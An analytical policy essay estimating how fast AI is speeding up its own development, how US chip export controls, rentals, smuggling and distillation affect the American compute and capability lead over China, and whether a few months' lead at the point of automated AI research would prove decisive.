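Anthropic argues in *When AI builds itself* that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that only evidence from inside AI companies can. It reports that the share of its approved code written by AI rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 per cent in May 2026. The code each engineer merged per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. In a comparison of research decisions, Claude Mythos Preview did better than human researchers in 64 per cent of cases in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for models released in 2025.

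None of this measures the pace of progress directly. AI can write more code than a project needs, and choosing the next step in a project is easier than choosing which project is worth a year's compute. Measurements that track progress more closely also show smaller gains. Code per engineer rose eightfold, Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them about four times as productive, and METR estimated in November that the company's models were improving about twice as fast. The comparison is loose because these figures cover different periods, but the rise in code per engineer is not a sound estimate of how much faster the models are improving.

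Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, published in September, counts research work that AI carries out under only high-level human supervision. Chan and colleagues report that the share of such work rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. Even if accurate, the figure implies a modest direct effect. If AI did 26 per cent of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go 1 / (1 − 0.26), or about 1.35, times as fast. At 80 per cent it would go five times as fast, and at 99 per cent a hundred times, so the last few tasks to automate matter most. This relationship is Amdahl's law, which The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* applies to Anthropic's human code review.

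Self-reported productivity deserves particular suspicion. METR (2026) reviewed the staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report and found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, and earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. METR did not conclude that the danger was lower than Anthropic claimed, and it faulted the report for overlooking that AI might speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

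In the system card it released with Claude Opus 5.5 in September, Anthropic found no sustained doubling of the pace of progress. METR later estimated a twofold speed-up, but its margin of error is wide, so the estimate doesn't necessarily contradict Anthropic's finding. Ramez Naam found slower growth on real tasks at OpenAI than on benchmarks, which is also evidence against a runaway loop already being under way.

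OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used for internal AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues read this as a sign that AI has become far more valuable in research. But it is also a large increase in effort, and if progress speeds up only a little as a result, the return to research is falling.

### Whether the loop already sustains itself

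A one-off speed-up is different from a loop that keeps accelerating. A tool that doubles everyone's productivity makes progress twice as fast and then leaves it there. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress would continue to accelerate if the supply of researchers and chips stopped growing. In their model it does if the product of three numbers is greater than 1:

- the return to research, meaning how fast algorithms improve relative to how fast research effort grows;
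- how much research effort rises when models become more capable;
- how much more capable models become when algorithms improve.

They put the first at 1 and the third at 6.5, so the second must be greater than 1 / 6.5, or about 0.15. This means each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index must raise research productivity by more than about 15 per cent.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate how close AI has come by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Early in that period there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. By the end, Anthropic's staff reported the fourfold gain. That is a compound gain of about 9 per cent a point, which is less than the loop needs to speed up without limit. They consider the fourfold figure very likely too high, so the true shortfall is probably larger.

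But 9 per cent is an average, and the latest models matter more than the early ones. If productivity doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four, the recent gain would be about 19 per cent a point, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues agree that the effect is probably growing and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

The threshold is uncertain too. They assume that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, but they also list an estimate of ten times. The higher estimate would roughly double the return to research and lower the threshold to about 7 per cent, which the reported productivity gain would already exceed. But technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. Even a twofold gain is about 4 per cent a point, which is below the threshold under either assumption. The calculation is most useful for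 showing which numbers matter, and a government can't yet use it to determine whether AI has passed the threshold.

### Why experts disagree

Few researchers deny that there is a feedback loop in which AI helps build better AI, but they disagree about how strong it is. Chan and colleagues think AI is on track to automate most AI research within a few years and that the existing evidence is consistent with an explosion in AI progress. But they call that evidence preliminary and sometimes mixed, and agree that productivity gains are not yet large enough to start an explosion. Cunningham and colleagues consider compute bottlenecks among the best evidence against one. Arvind Narayanan doubts that handing tasks to AI will make research as a whole much faster.

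The Decoder reports that Anthropic thinks progress is unlikely to stall, whether from shortages of energy or chips or because current trends level off. Anthropic warns of runaway progress but does not claim that it is already happening, since it still expects people to direct its research for now.

In a METR survey in August 2025, experts gave a median 20 per cent chance that effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more chips, would be growing three times as fast by 2029. Superforecasters gave 8 per cent. Both groups answered before most of the evidence from inside Anthropic existed, and forecasters of both kinds have tended to underestimate AI progress, so both figures are probably too low today.

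Measurement could settle some of the dispute. Cunningham and colleagues propose giving research teams inside AI companies randomly chosen amounts of labour and experimental compute, then comparing how much progress they make. This would be expensive. It would be much cheaper to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. The gap between the first two answers would be more useful to a government deciding whether to restrict chips than another forecast of when AGI will arrive.

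## Whether chip controls preserve a lead, how soon and at what cost

Chip controls preserve a lead only if they leave Chinese companies with much less compute than they would otherwise have, and do so before the threshold. China does not publish how many AI chips it has, so outsiders have to estimate both the gap and how a policy affects it.

### Why estimates of the gap range from 3 to 100

The published ratios differ mostly because they count different things. CSIS projected that by the end of 2025 the United States would have 14.3 million AI accelerators (chips specialised for AI) and China 4.6 million. It counted every chip equally, however powerful. China's total included 1.9 million of Nvidia's weakened H20s and B20s. An H20 has about 15 per cent of an H100's total processing performance (TPP), so if all 1.9 million were H20s, they would equal about 285,000 H100s. The projection also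 left out smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, which makes China look weaker than it is.

Estimates that account for performance show a wider gap. Just Security cites a Federal Reserve analysis from October 2025 that put the United States' share of the world's high-end AI compute at 74 per cent and China's at 14 per cent. Rhodium Group compares the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms. According to ChinaTalk, the Institute for Progress compares only the leading AI companies and finds a sixteenfold gap, even when it includes the compute that the Chinese companies rent. Gaps between companies can be wider than gaps between countries because American AI companies spend so heavily. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers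 MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

The ratio of American to Chinese computing power is largest for new chip production. Anthropic calls the existing controls "incredibly successful" and cites a comparison of Huawei's output with Nvidia's. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips this year to have less than 4 per cent of the combined computing power of Nvidia's, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. In testimony in June, David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, estimated that American chip production in 2026 would be equivalent to 6.89 million Nvidia B300s, and Huawei's to between 62,000 and 160,000.

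| Source of estimate | What it compares | US advantage |
|---|---|---|
| CSIS, end of 2025 | Number of chips, without smuggled or rented ones | 3 times |
| Federal Reserve, October 2025 | Shares of the world's high-end AI compute | 5 times |
| Rhodium Group, 2027, before stricter enforcement | US installed compute and all compute available to Chinese firms | 6 times |
| Institute for Progress, 2026 | Compute of the leading AI companies, including rentals | 16 times |
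| Feith, 2026 | New American chips and new Huawei chips | 43 to 111 times |

Production figures indicate how the gap would change if China had only its own chips. They are a poor guide to the present gap because China still relies mainly on American-designed chips, which the Institute for Progress expects to provide about 65 per cent of China's compute even in 2027.

China's total is uncertain too. In April, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated it at the equivalent of 2.8 million H100s. One author counted chips from every known source, and another worked backwards from what Chinese models need for training and use. They independently reached nearly the same number, but were confident of it only to within a factor of ten. ServerNews reports a later estimate of 4.6 million from the Institute for Progress, which is unrelated to CSIS's count of 4.6 million accelerators. In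 November, ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* put the chips that Chinese companies rent for frontier work at about 1.2 million H100s and all rentals at roughly a fifth of China's supply, which implies a total of about 6 million.

Part of that increase reflects real growth in China's compute, which the Institute for Progress expects to rise from 4.6 million to 8.8 million H100s by the end of 2027. At that rate, 2.8 million in April would have become only about 4 million by November. The rest of the increase comes from different methods and guesses, and it changes the estimated gap by nearly as much as some of the policies under debate would.

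### Two policies and China's own chips

Rhodium estimates how the gap would develop under two American policies. Under the transactional policy, Trump bargains with Beijing and lets Chinese companies rent advanced chips through large American cloud providers. The gap peaks at sevenfold in 2027, then falls by 2030 to fivefold if China struggles to expand its own chip production, or to threefold if it succeeds.

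In the strict scenario, the US government enforces the limits on rented chips, stops smuggling and withdraws the licences for H200 sales. The gap doubles in 2027, from 6 times to 12 times. By 2030 it is 17 times if Chinese production expands slowly and 5 times if it expands quickly.

A lenient American policy and a weak Chinese chip industry therefore lead to the same figure, 5 times, as a strict policy and a strong industry. American policy on rentals and smuggling matters most in 2027 and 2028, and after that the output of Chinese factories matters at least as much. Rhodium thinks the most likely outcome is an inconsistent mix of the two policies, because fear of Chinese retaliation and the changing influence of technology executives in the White House will keep Trump from committing to either. Even the transactional policy works only if officials block smuggling and unregulated rentals,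 because a Chinese company has no reason to accept conditions on a rental if it can get the same chips without them.

### From compute to months

The Institute for Progress's estimate of about 13 months for a sixteenfold advantage, or 3.25 months per doubling, makes it possible to put these ratios in terms of time:

lead in months = 3.25 × log₂(compute ratio).

The institute also estimates that Chinese companies make up about half of the lead through distillation. The formula depends only on the change in the ratio, so it also works with Rhodium's national ratios, as long as the leading companies' share of each country's compute stays about the same.

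| Comparison | Ratio | Months gained | After distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict enforcement in 2027, before and after | 6 to 12 | 3.3 | 1.6 |
| Transactional or strict policy, 2027 | 7 or 12 | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| The same in 2030, slow Chinese chip growth | 5 or 17 | 5.7 | 2.9 |
| The same in 2030, fast Chinese chip growth | 3 or 5 | 2.4 | 1.2 |

The second row better measures the choice a government faces in 2027, because the gap also grows a little under the transactional policy. By that measure, strict enforcement gains about two and a half months, or a little over one month if distillation continues. That is a modest amount of time for safety work, but it could still be valuable if much happens in each month near the threshold.

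### How the conversion could fail

The formula assumes that future progress will be about as fast as past progress. If a country with a sixteenth of the compute catches up with today's frontier in 13 months, the combined effect of more chips and better algorithms must be growing about 13-fold a year, roughly what four times as much compute and algorithms three times as efficient would give. If AI sped up its own development and doubled the pace of progress, each doubling of the compute gap would add only about 1.6 months to the lead. The leader's models would be as far ahead in ability as before, but the follower would reach their current level in half the time. But if the leader's progress compounded faster than its rival's, its lead would grow each month. People who expect rapid self-improvement therefore can't just multiply today's 3.25 months by the number of doublings.

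A national ratio is also a poor guide to what one determined government could do. CSIS expects Beijing to concentrate its chips so that at least one Chinese laboratory can match American ones. Half of the 4.6 million H100s in the Institute for Progress's estimate would be nearly twice what ChinaTalk says Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. But Beijing would have to take those chips from companies that use them to serve customers, and combine Huawei and Nvidia hardware spread across many sites. CSIS thinks combining hardware this way will stop working once a single frontier model needs millions of chips, which it expects by 2030.

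The estimate for distillation is the least certain part. According to ChinaTalk, the institute based it on useful but scarce evidence, such as DeepSeek's experiments with its R1 model. If distillation shortens the lead by a fixed six or seven months rather than by half, another doubling would still add the full 3.25 months. But if Chinese companies could copy each new model on a fixed schedule, with compute to spare, the doubling would add nothing.

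Distillation may also become harder. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports that Anthropic's countermeasures have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent, though the company doubts that this will last. Stopping distillation completely would add about six and a half months to the lead, twice as much as doubling the compute gap would. It would also make chip controls more valuable, because Chinese companies would recover less of the lead that the controls create.

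Export controls created only part of the gap. Kyle Chan of Brookings told a House committee in April that Chinese AI companies, particularly start-ups, lack capital as well as chips. Zhipu would still have a smaller budget than Anthropic if the controls were lifted.

### Why "six months" of compute may be one month of AI

The six months of AI lead in the title of ChinaTalk's November article on limiting rented chips is a delay in compute, so it doesn't necessarily contradict these small numbers. The article's model measures how much later China's supply of compute reaches a given level, counting only clusters of more than 2,000 chips. For every 10 percentage points of rented compute that the rule stops, the delay grows by slightly more than a month by the end of 2028, so stopping a little under 60 per cent would produce a six-month delay.

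ChinaTalk warns that the gap in model capability is probably narrower. Rented chips make up about a third of the compute that China can use for frontier training, so blocking 60 per cent of those rentals removes a fifth of it. The American advantage then grows by a factor of 1.25, or about a third of a doubling. At 3.25 months per doubling, that is worth about one month of capability, before accounting for distillation. The figure would be somewhat higher if Chinese companies had been about to rent a larger share of their chips, as the Institute for Progress expected.

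China's stock of chips roughly doubles each year, while the combination of chips and algorithms behind frontier models has grown much faster. Losing a fifth of the chips therefore sets the stock back by several months, but sets the models back by much less time.

### How long each control takes

Limits on renting chips work fastest. Data centres over the limit have until February to get a licence, so Chinese companies could lose much of their rented compute within months. This would affect models over the rest of the year, as training runs that would have used rented chips start late or not at all.

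A ban on selling chips works more slowly than a ban on renting them out, because the buyer keeps the chips it already has. Suppose China's stock of chips would otherwise double every year, and a sales ban stops a third of each year's purchases. After one year the stock would be 17 per cent smaller than without the ban, which adds 0.9 months to the lead by the same formula. After two years it would be 25 per cent smaller, which adds 1.3 months. A perfectly enforced rental ban might take away a third of the stock at once, which would add 1.9 months.

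The first controls on AI chips took even longer to take effect because they were badly designed. Lennart Heim, then at RAND, pointed out in ChinaTalk's *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute* that Nvidia got around the 2022 limits with new chips that were just as effective, and that Washington took a year to close the loophole. DeepSeek had reportedly bought 20,000 A100s before the controls tightened. Heim rejected the claim that DeepSeek's success in January 2025 proved the controls had failed, arguing that controls affect how many chips a country can get over the long term and do not stop a particular model. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) similarly argues that controls affect a whole industry more easily than one training run.

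Controls on the machines that make chips take several years to have an effect, because factories can keep using the machines they have and buyers stock up if they see a ban coming. ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI Will Match America's* reports that Chinese firms learned in July 2024 of restrictions that Washington imposed in December, and that by December they had bought enough high-bandwidth memory for the next few years. AI chips need this fast memory to keep their processors supplied with data. Some companies on the American blacklist built bridges to neighbouring buildings that were not on it, to use the equipment there.

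The researcher David Manheim once posed a dilemma based on these lags: if powerful AI is near, export controls come too late, and if it is far off, they hardly matter. He is right about the timing for chipmaking machines and largely right for chip sales. If AI takes over AI research in 2027, only restrictions on rentals would have time to do much, and by these estimates they would gain at most about two months.

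The second half is right about chip sales, because China can replace American chips with its own given enough time, but not about chipmaking machines, which determine how much time China needs. In Rhodium's strict scenario, the American advantage in 2030 is 17 times if Chinese production grows slowly and 5 times if it grows fast. That difference amounts to nearly six months of lead, and no other choice in these estimates changes the lead more.

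The dilemma also leaves out intermediate dates. If automated research arrives between 2028 and 2030, the most likely period on present evidence, a sales ban imposed now would have had two to four years to work, and China would probably still be short of chips. A government that doesn't know when automated research will arrive has a reason to use several controls, because each suits a different arrival date.

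### Smuggled and rented chips

Remote access accounts for nearly a quarter of China's compute and smuggling for another fifth, according to Institute for Progress estimates in the Hindustan Times. Other estimates vary widely. In April ChinaTalk estimated that rentals alone supplied more than a third, but it now estimates a fifth, using a newer model. Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* cites an Epoch AI estimate that smuggled chips make up about a third of China's compute, and possibly most of it.

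One independent figure supports the lower estimate. The research firm SemiAnalysis says restricted chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached China, as summarised in AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). An H100 needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts including its server and cooling, so this would be equivalent to about a million H100s, close to a fifth of 4.6 million. Newer chips do more work for the same power, so the true share may be higher.

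Smugglers use several routes. The non-profit C4ADS, which Tom's Hardware says gets most of its money from the US government, found universities buying restricted chips inside large contracts for other equipment. It also traced $13.4 million of chips through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2022 and 2025, some supposedly for testing. Shell companies that hide the real buyer were the largest channel. Small, scattered purchases like these are hard to stop at a border. On 30 November Nvidia said it had deployed technology that tracks where its chips are, which should make smuggling harder.

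Rented chips are easier to find because they sit in a few large buildings. Three data centres in Johor, in southern Malaysia, hold about 94 per cent of the overseas compute that Epoch tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants, so officials could cover most of it by inspecting those three sites.

But officials also have to decide which systems the November rule covers, since it exempts those that only recommend content. The operator of the two largest Johor sites gets 69 per cent of its revenue from a company with a leading short-video platform, which ChinaTalk takes to be ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. If officials accept that a data centre serves only a recommendation system, or fail to check, much of the capacity could escape the limit. Middlemen might also lease chips in countries that attract less attention, such as Japan or Kazakhstan, and Chinese companies can still rent chips in the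 United States. ChinaTalk doubts that the Commerce Department will enforce the rule firmly, because a week after the rule appeared Trump pressed Nvidia's board into bringing back Jensen Huang.

### The first weeks of the November rule

Chinese developers already report delays. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that Zhipu expected to release its GLM-5.5 model in November but has fallen behind, and a source told Reuters that the new limits could delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later. The article also reports that the gap between Moonshot's major releases could grow from six months to more than a year if it loses all its overseas compute, according to a person familiar with the company. Tencent's president has told analysts that the company's model training will slow.

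These reports are weak evidence of how much the rule does. It had been in force for only a week when Reuters reported Zhipu's delay, and a model due in November should have finished most of its training by then. Existing providers also have until February to get licences. American companies had also begun to block distillation. Kyle Chan told VOA that this would affect updates to existing models sooner, while limits on rentals would mainly affect the large training runs behind new models. Companies may also blame American policy for delays that had other causes.

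Suppliers' reactions are better evidence, because they lose money by them. ChinaTalk reports that Oracle dropped a deal with Tencent in early November, before the rule appeared, after American officials had raised concerns. The deal would reportedly have given Tencent the use of 100,000 chips for five years. AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis has since counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled. Data centres in Asia now have spare capacity, according to *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* in Tom's Hardware. TSMC and Samsung have paused some chip shipments to Chinese designers under the part of the rule that covers foreign factories, including shipments to phone makers such as Xiaomi, which are unlikely to train frontier models.

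Preventing growth in China's computing power may matter more than taking away chips it already uses. ByteDance and Alibaba had applied to put 1.12 million H200s in data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, enough to roughly double the compute that China rents. BIS returned the applications without acting on them.

Chip controls hurt China's smaller AI companies more than its largest ones. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance have other income and stockpiles of chips, and they get priority for the best Chinese chips. Moonshot, MiniMax, DeepSeek and Zhipu do not make a profit and need new models to raise money, so a long delay in releasing them could ruin some of these companies. If their engineers and chips then went to the larger companies, China would have fewer AI developers but would concentrate its resources more, and the strongest developer might lose less than the average one. Some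 engineers may also leave the country, which would be a more lasting loss for China.

### What Chinese factories can replace

By the TPP measure, one B300 equals about 3.4 H100s, so Feith's range for Huawei's 2026 output is equivalent to between 210,000 and 540,000 H100s. At that rate, Huawei would need two to five years to replace the million or so that Chinese companies rent abroad.

Memory limits China's production of AI chips more than anything else, according to Epoch AI. The Chinese company CXMT has begun to make HBM3, a generation of high-bandwidth memory that South Korean suppliers began shipping in 2022, but only a fifth of the HBM3 it makes is usable. Huawei also depends on the factories of SMIC, which is expanding slowly and cannot make the most advanced chips. A shortage of chipmaking machines causes much of the trouble at both companies. CSIS reported that Huawei was testing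 its own version of the most advanced lithography machine and aimed to make chips with it in 2026, but Huawei has given no public sign of reaching that goal.

UBS estimates that Chinese companies could supply nearly 90 per cent of China's AI processors in 2028, up from 40 per cent last year. But China could still be short of chips, because Chinese chipmakers' share will approach 100 per cent if Washington and Beijing both keep Nvidia out, however few chips they make. A better sign of progress is that Huawei now expects to offer its next training chip, the Ascend 960DT, in the first quarter of 2027, nine months earlier than planned.

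Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows China's technology industry, calls 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs. A cluster can be fast enough on paper and still be nearly useless for training if it keeps breaking down. This is one reason counting Huawei's chips in H100-equivalents probably overstates what they add.

### Do controls speed up self-sufficiency?

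Huawei's share of China's AI processor market doubled in two years, reaching a fifth in 2025, while Washington tightened its controls. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) observes that controls correlate with faster Chinese chip production. The controls may have caused the increase, but the correlation would also appear if Beijing had decided to expand production regardless of them.

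Beijing's choices suggest that American export controls are not the main cause of its drive for self-sufficiency in chips. It was subsidising its chip industry before the controls began, and when Washington offered H200 chips, Beijing kept most of them out. If the controls were the main cause, the offer should have weakened that drive.

Controls seem to affect Chinese companies, which would rather buy Nvidia's chips. DeepSeek is moving its software from Nvidia's tools to Huawei's, and Alibaba will train more of its Qwen models on chips from its own subsidiary. Engineers who rewrite software for Huawei's chips make those chips easier for everyone else to use, and they will stay easier to use if the controls end. Kyle Chan expects the gap with American models to widen in the near term but China's AI industry to become less vulnerable over time.

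Huawei is currently short of memory and factory capacity, not customers, so this faster adoption would not quickly produce more chips. Extra orders would join the queue, though they may also help pay for the next factory. Controls on chipmaking machines limit supply directly. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* finds that they make it costlier for China to produce chips at scale.

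Controls on chips probably bring forward the software and demand for Chinese chips by some years, while controls on chipmaking machines delay the supply. The delay in supply looks like the stronger effect until about 2030. The worst combination for Washington is to ban chips but allow sales of the machines, because Chinese factories then have both a protected market and the equipment to serve it.

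### Efficiency born of scarcity

Critics say scarcity also makes Chinese researchers more inventive. The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* points to DeepSeek's R1, which nearly matched OpenAI's o1 without the best chips. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* credits Chinese companies with leading the world in research on making models efficient, including DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention, which reduces the memory a model needs while it runs. Moonshot attributes the improvement in its Kimi K3 to changes in architecture and denies that distillation was responsible.

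These efficiency gains are real, but they narrow the gap only if American companies can't use them. If a published method doubles the efficiency of everyone's chips, a sixteenfold advantage stays sixteenfold. A method known only to Chinese companies would halve that advantage, narrowing the gap by about three months, for as long as it stayed secret. But DeepSeek and Moonshot publish much of their work. As Anson Ho of Epoch AI argues, American companies can also run more experiments, so there is little reason to expect them to find fewer such methods. A shortage of chips may well direct Chinese research towards efficiency without making it more productive overall.

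### Lost sales and retaliation

Huang has valued China's AI market at $50 billion a year. If strict enforcement cost American companies all of that and gained the 2.5 months in the table, each month of lead would cost $20 billion in sales, or about $40 billion after accounting for distillation. This is close to an upper limit, because sales are not profits and Beijing would block many of the purchases anyway. While chips are scarce, Nvidia can also sell them to other buyers, and sales to American buyers add to the American lead. The cost will rise once supply catches up with demand and lost sales to China become harder to replace.

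Restricting rentals also deprives Washington of information. Rentals let it see what Chinese technology companies were doing, and the Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggested in May that this was one possible reason for leaving rentals unregulated. A company that moves its training to Huawei chips in Inner Mongolia is much harder to watch. This matters especially to anyone who wants a treaty or wants to know how close China is to automating AI research.

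Retaliation could be the largest cost, and the hardest to predict. In September 2025 BIS, the US export-control agency, extended its blacklist to companies at least half-owned by blacklisted firms. In October Beijing responded with sweeping licence requirements for rare earths. China dominates the processing of these metals, which are used in magnets, cars, weapons and chipmaking machines, so the requirements threatened industries far larger than AI. Within weeks Washington had suspended the blacklist extension and Beijing had suspended the licence requirements.

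The same could happen to the November rule, and a control that lasts only until the next round of talks gains little time. Restricting rentals for a few months delays some training runs, but a sales ban takes years to have its full effect. China's leverage over rare earths will weaken as other countries open mines and refineries, and US leverage over chips will weaken as Huawei expands. If the refineries open sooner than Chinese chip factories, the United States could tighten controls with less risk in a few years than now, though automated AI research may have begun by then.

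## Whether a lead at the threshold would last

Chip controls may add only a few months to the American lead, so their value depends on how quickly China could copy what the leader builds. Chinese companies have stayed close partly because American companies sell access to their best models. A company that automated AI research could stop selling access to its best model and use it only to build the next one.

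### How followers catch up, and what secrecy would stop

The easiest way to catch up is to read what the leader publishes, because a paper saves the follower many failed experiments. The leader can stop publishing, but any model it releases still shows competitors what is possible. OpenAI previewed o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, and about four months later DeepSeek released R1, which was nearly as good. Competitors learn much less from a model that the leader never releases.

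A competitor that hires staff from the leading company gains knowledge that no paper contains, including which ideas failed. Staff can change jobs whether or not the company releases its models. But if AI does most of the research, employees may understand less of how the newest model works, and a competitor would then learn less by hiring them.

Distillation works only while the follower can query the stronger model and train on its answers. *Five ways the US and China clash over AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the US government has accused half a dozen Chinese companies of doing this on an "industrial scale", an accusation Beijing calls unfounded. If the leader keeps its best model to itself, the follower can copy only older ones. But the leader would then lose revenue that pays for its chips, so it may not be able to afford this for long.

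Secrecy gives the least protection against theft. A model's weights are files, and anyone who steals them and has enough chips can run the model without knowing how its developer trained it. An unreleased model's weights are also on servers, and they are worth more to a thief because there is no other way to get the model. But a stolen copy lacks the leader's later improvements, and a country with a sixteenth of the leader's chips can run only about a sixteenth as many copies.

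An open-weight release gives those same files to everyone. This does little to help China catch up, because American companies don't release their best models this way. OpenAI released the open-weight gpt-oss-120b in August 2025 and the closed GPT-5 two days later. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, gpt-oss-120b scored 140.8 and GPT-5 scored 150. The best open-weight models now come from China, so they mainly help other Chinese developers and companies in other countries.

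A leader that stopped publishing and selling would therefore have to worry most about spies, so securing its model weights is at least as important to keeping its lead as another round of chip controls.

### How far behind followers are now

Researchers usually measure a lag by finding the older American model that a new Chinese or open-weight model matches and counting the months between their releases. In May 2026 Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight models since January had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, or 8 points on its index. GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out more than eight months apart, also differ by roughly 8 points, so four months may be an underestimate.

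*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July paper from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), measured only hacking ability. AISI gave models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and had them attack simulated company networks, one of which would take a human expert about 20 hours to break into. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 matched a four-month-old American model on the short tasks and a nearly seven-month-old one on the networks.

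The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, scores models with a method borrowed from school examinations. The method estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together. On CAISI's scale, 400 extra points multiply a model's odds of solving a task by ten. CAISI (2026) scored DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800 points and GPT-5.5 at 1,260, which makes GPT-5.5's odds about 14 times higher. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 per cent of the time. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) used the same method.

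| Test | Follower | American model it matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, many benchmarks | Best open-weight models since January 2026 | Various | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, five fields | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5 | 8 months |
| DeepSeek's own choice of tests | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | 2 months |
| CAISI, overall ability | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| AISI, short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
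| AISI, simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5 | Nearly 7 months |

DeepSeek V4 Pro's lag is four times as long on CAISI's tests as on the ones DeepSeek chose. Some of CAISI's tests are private, so developers can't have trained their models on those questions. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* finds that the lag is almost twice as long as public benchmarks show. A lag of six to eight months in general ability is therefore more believable than one of two to four months.

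It's also unclear whether the gap is closing. AISI found lags of six to ten months in hacking through most of 2025, so the gap has narrowed on its tests. But Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) says the overall gap has widened slightly since October 2025.

Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, seemed to nearly erase the U.S. lead. It beat the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI in a test of front-end coding (building the part of a website that users see), according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that the gap had narrowed to "a matter of weeks", as quoted in Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.*

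A joint test a week later had different results, although it covered only hacking. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested whether models could exploit 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser. The best American models managed to run arbitrary code using 20 of the 41 flaws on average, and Kimi K3 using none. In a simulated attack with 32 steps, K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models averaged between 28 and 29 steps. UK AISI and CAISI did not convert these results into a lead in months.

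The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why K3 is so weak at hacking. American companies block many hacking requests in the models they sell, so a distiller would have less to copy. If that is the reason, K3 is an example of a follower that stayed weak in an ability because the leader withheld it. But Moonshot may instead have put less effort into training K3 to hack.

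None of these figures measures how far China trails the models American companies have not released. If American companies hold a model back for three months before release and Chinese companies release theirs at once, a measured lag of four months is really a lag of seven. Abiri argues that AI abilities spread too fast for any lead to last, but his evidence comes from years when companies sold access to most of their best models.

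### The argument for a decisive advantage

Amadori and colleagues collect statements from people who think a short lead could turn into domination of the world. The argument has four steps:

1. AI takes over AI research. If chips or energy then limit the pace, it helps to produce more of them.
2. The leader moves further ahead every month, until nobody can catch up.
3. It uses its AI to develop weapons and defences that rivals cannot answer, or to build far more of them than rivals can.
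4. It disables its rivals' forces, or threatens to, and shuts down their AI projects.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks a lead of a few months could be the difference between AI at roughly human level and AI that is clearly superhuman. He imagines robot factories producing thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile, which would remove the threat of nuclear retaliation. Hendrycks and his co-authors compare a country that alone has superintelligence to the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs.

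Some people who accept the first three steps don't want the fourth. Once it was clear that America would win, Aschenbrenner would offer China a share of the benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs. In return, China would accept limits on the spread of the technology. Amodei has written of an "eternal 1991" in which democracies keep the upper hand.

Anthropic put a date on the second step in an early pitch to investors, predicting that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up". Near the end of 2026, Chinese companies are still only months behind. That counts against the date, but it is little evidence on whether a lead would last once AI directs AI research, because people still direct most of it.

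### What six months are worth

Suppose capability means the amount of useful research that a country's AI can do in a month. If it doubles every *d* months and the leader is *L* months ahead, the leader can do

2^(*L*/*d*)

times as much as the follower. The table compares a six-month lead with what is left if theft or copying cuts it to one month.

| Capability doubles every | Advantage with a six-month lead | Advantage with a one-month lead |
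|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.4 times | 1.06 times |
| 4 months | 2.8 times | 1.2 times |
| 1 month | 64 times | 2 times |

If capability doubles yearly, a six-month lead gives only a 1.4-fold advantage, which the follower might make up for by spending more or concentrating on military uses. If capability doubles monthly, the same lead gives the leader 64 times the follower's research capacity. Imitation also matters far more at that speed, because a single theft could reduce the advantage from 64-fold to twofold.

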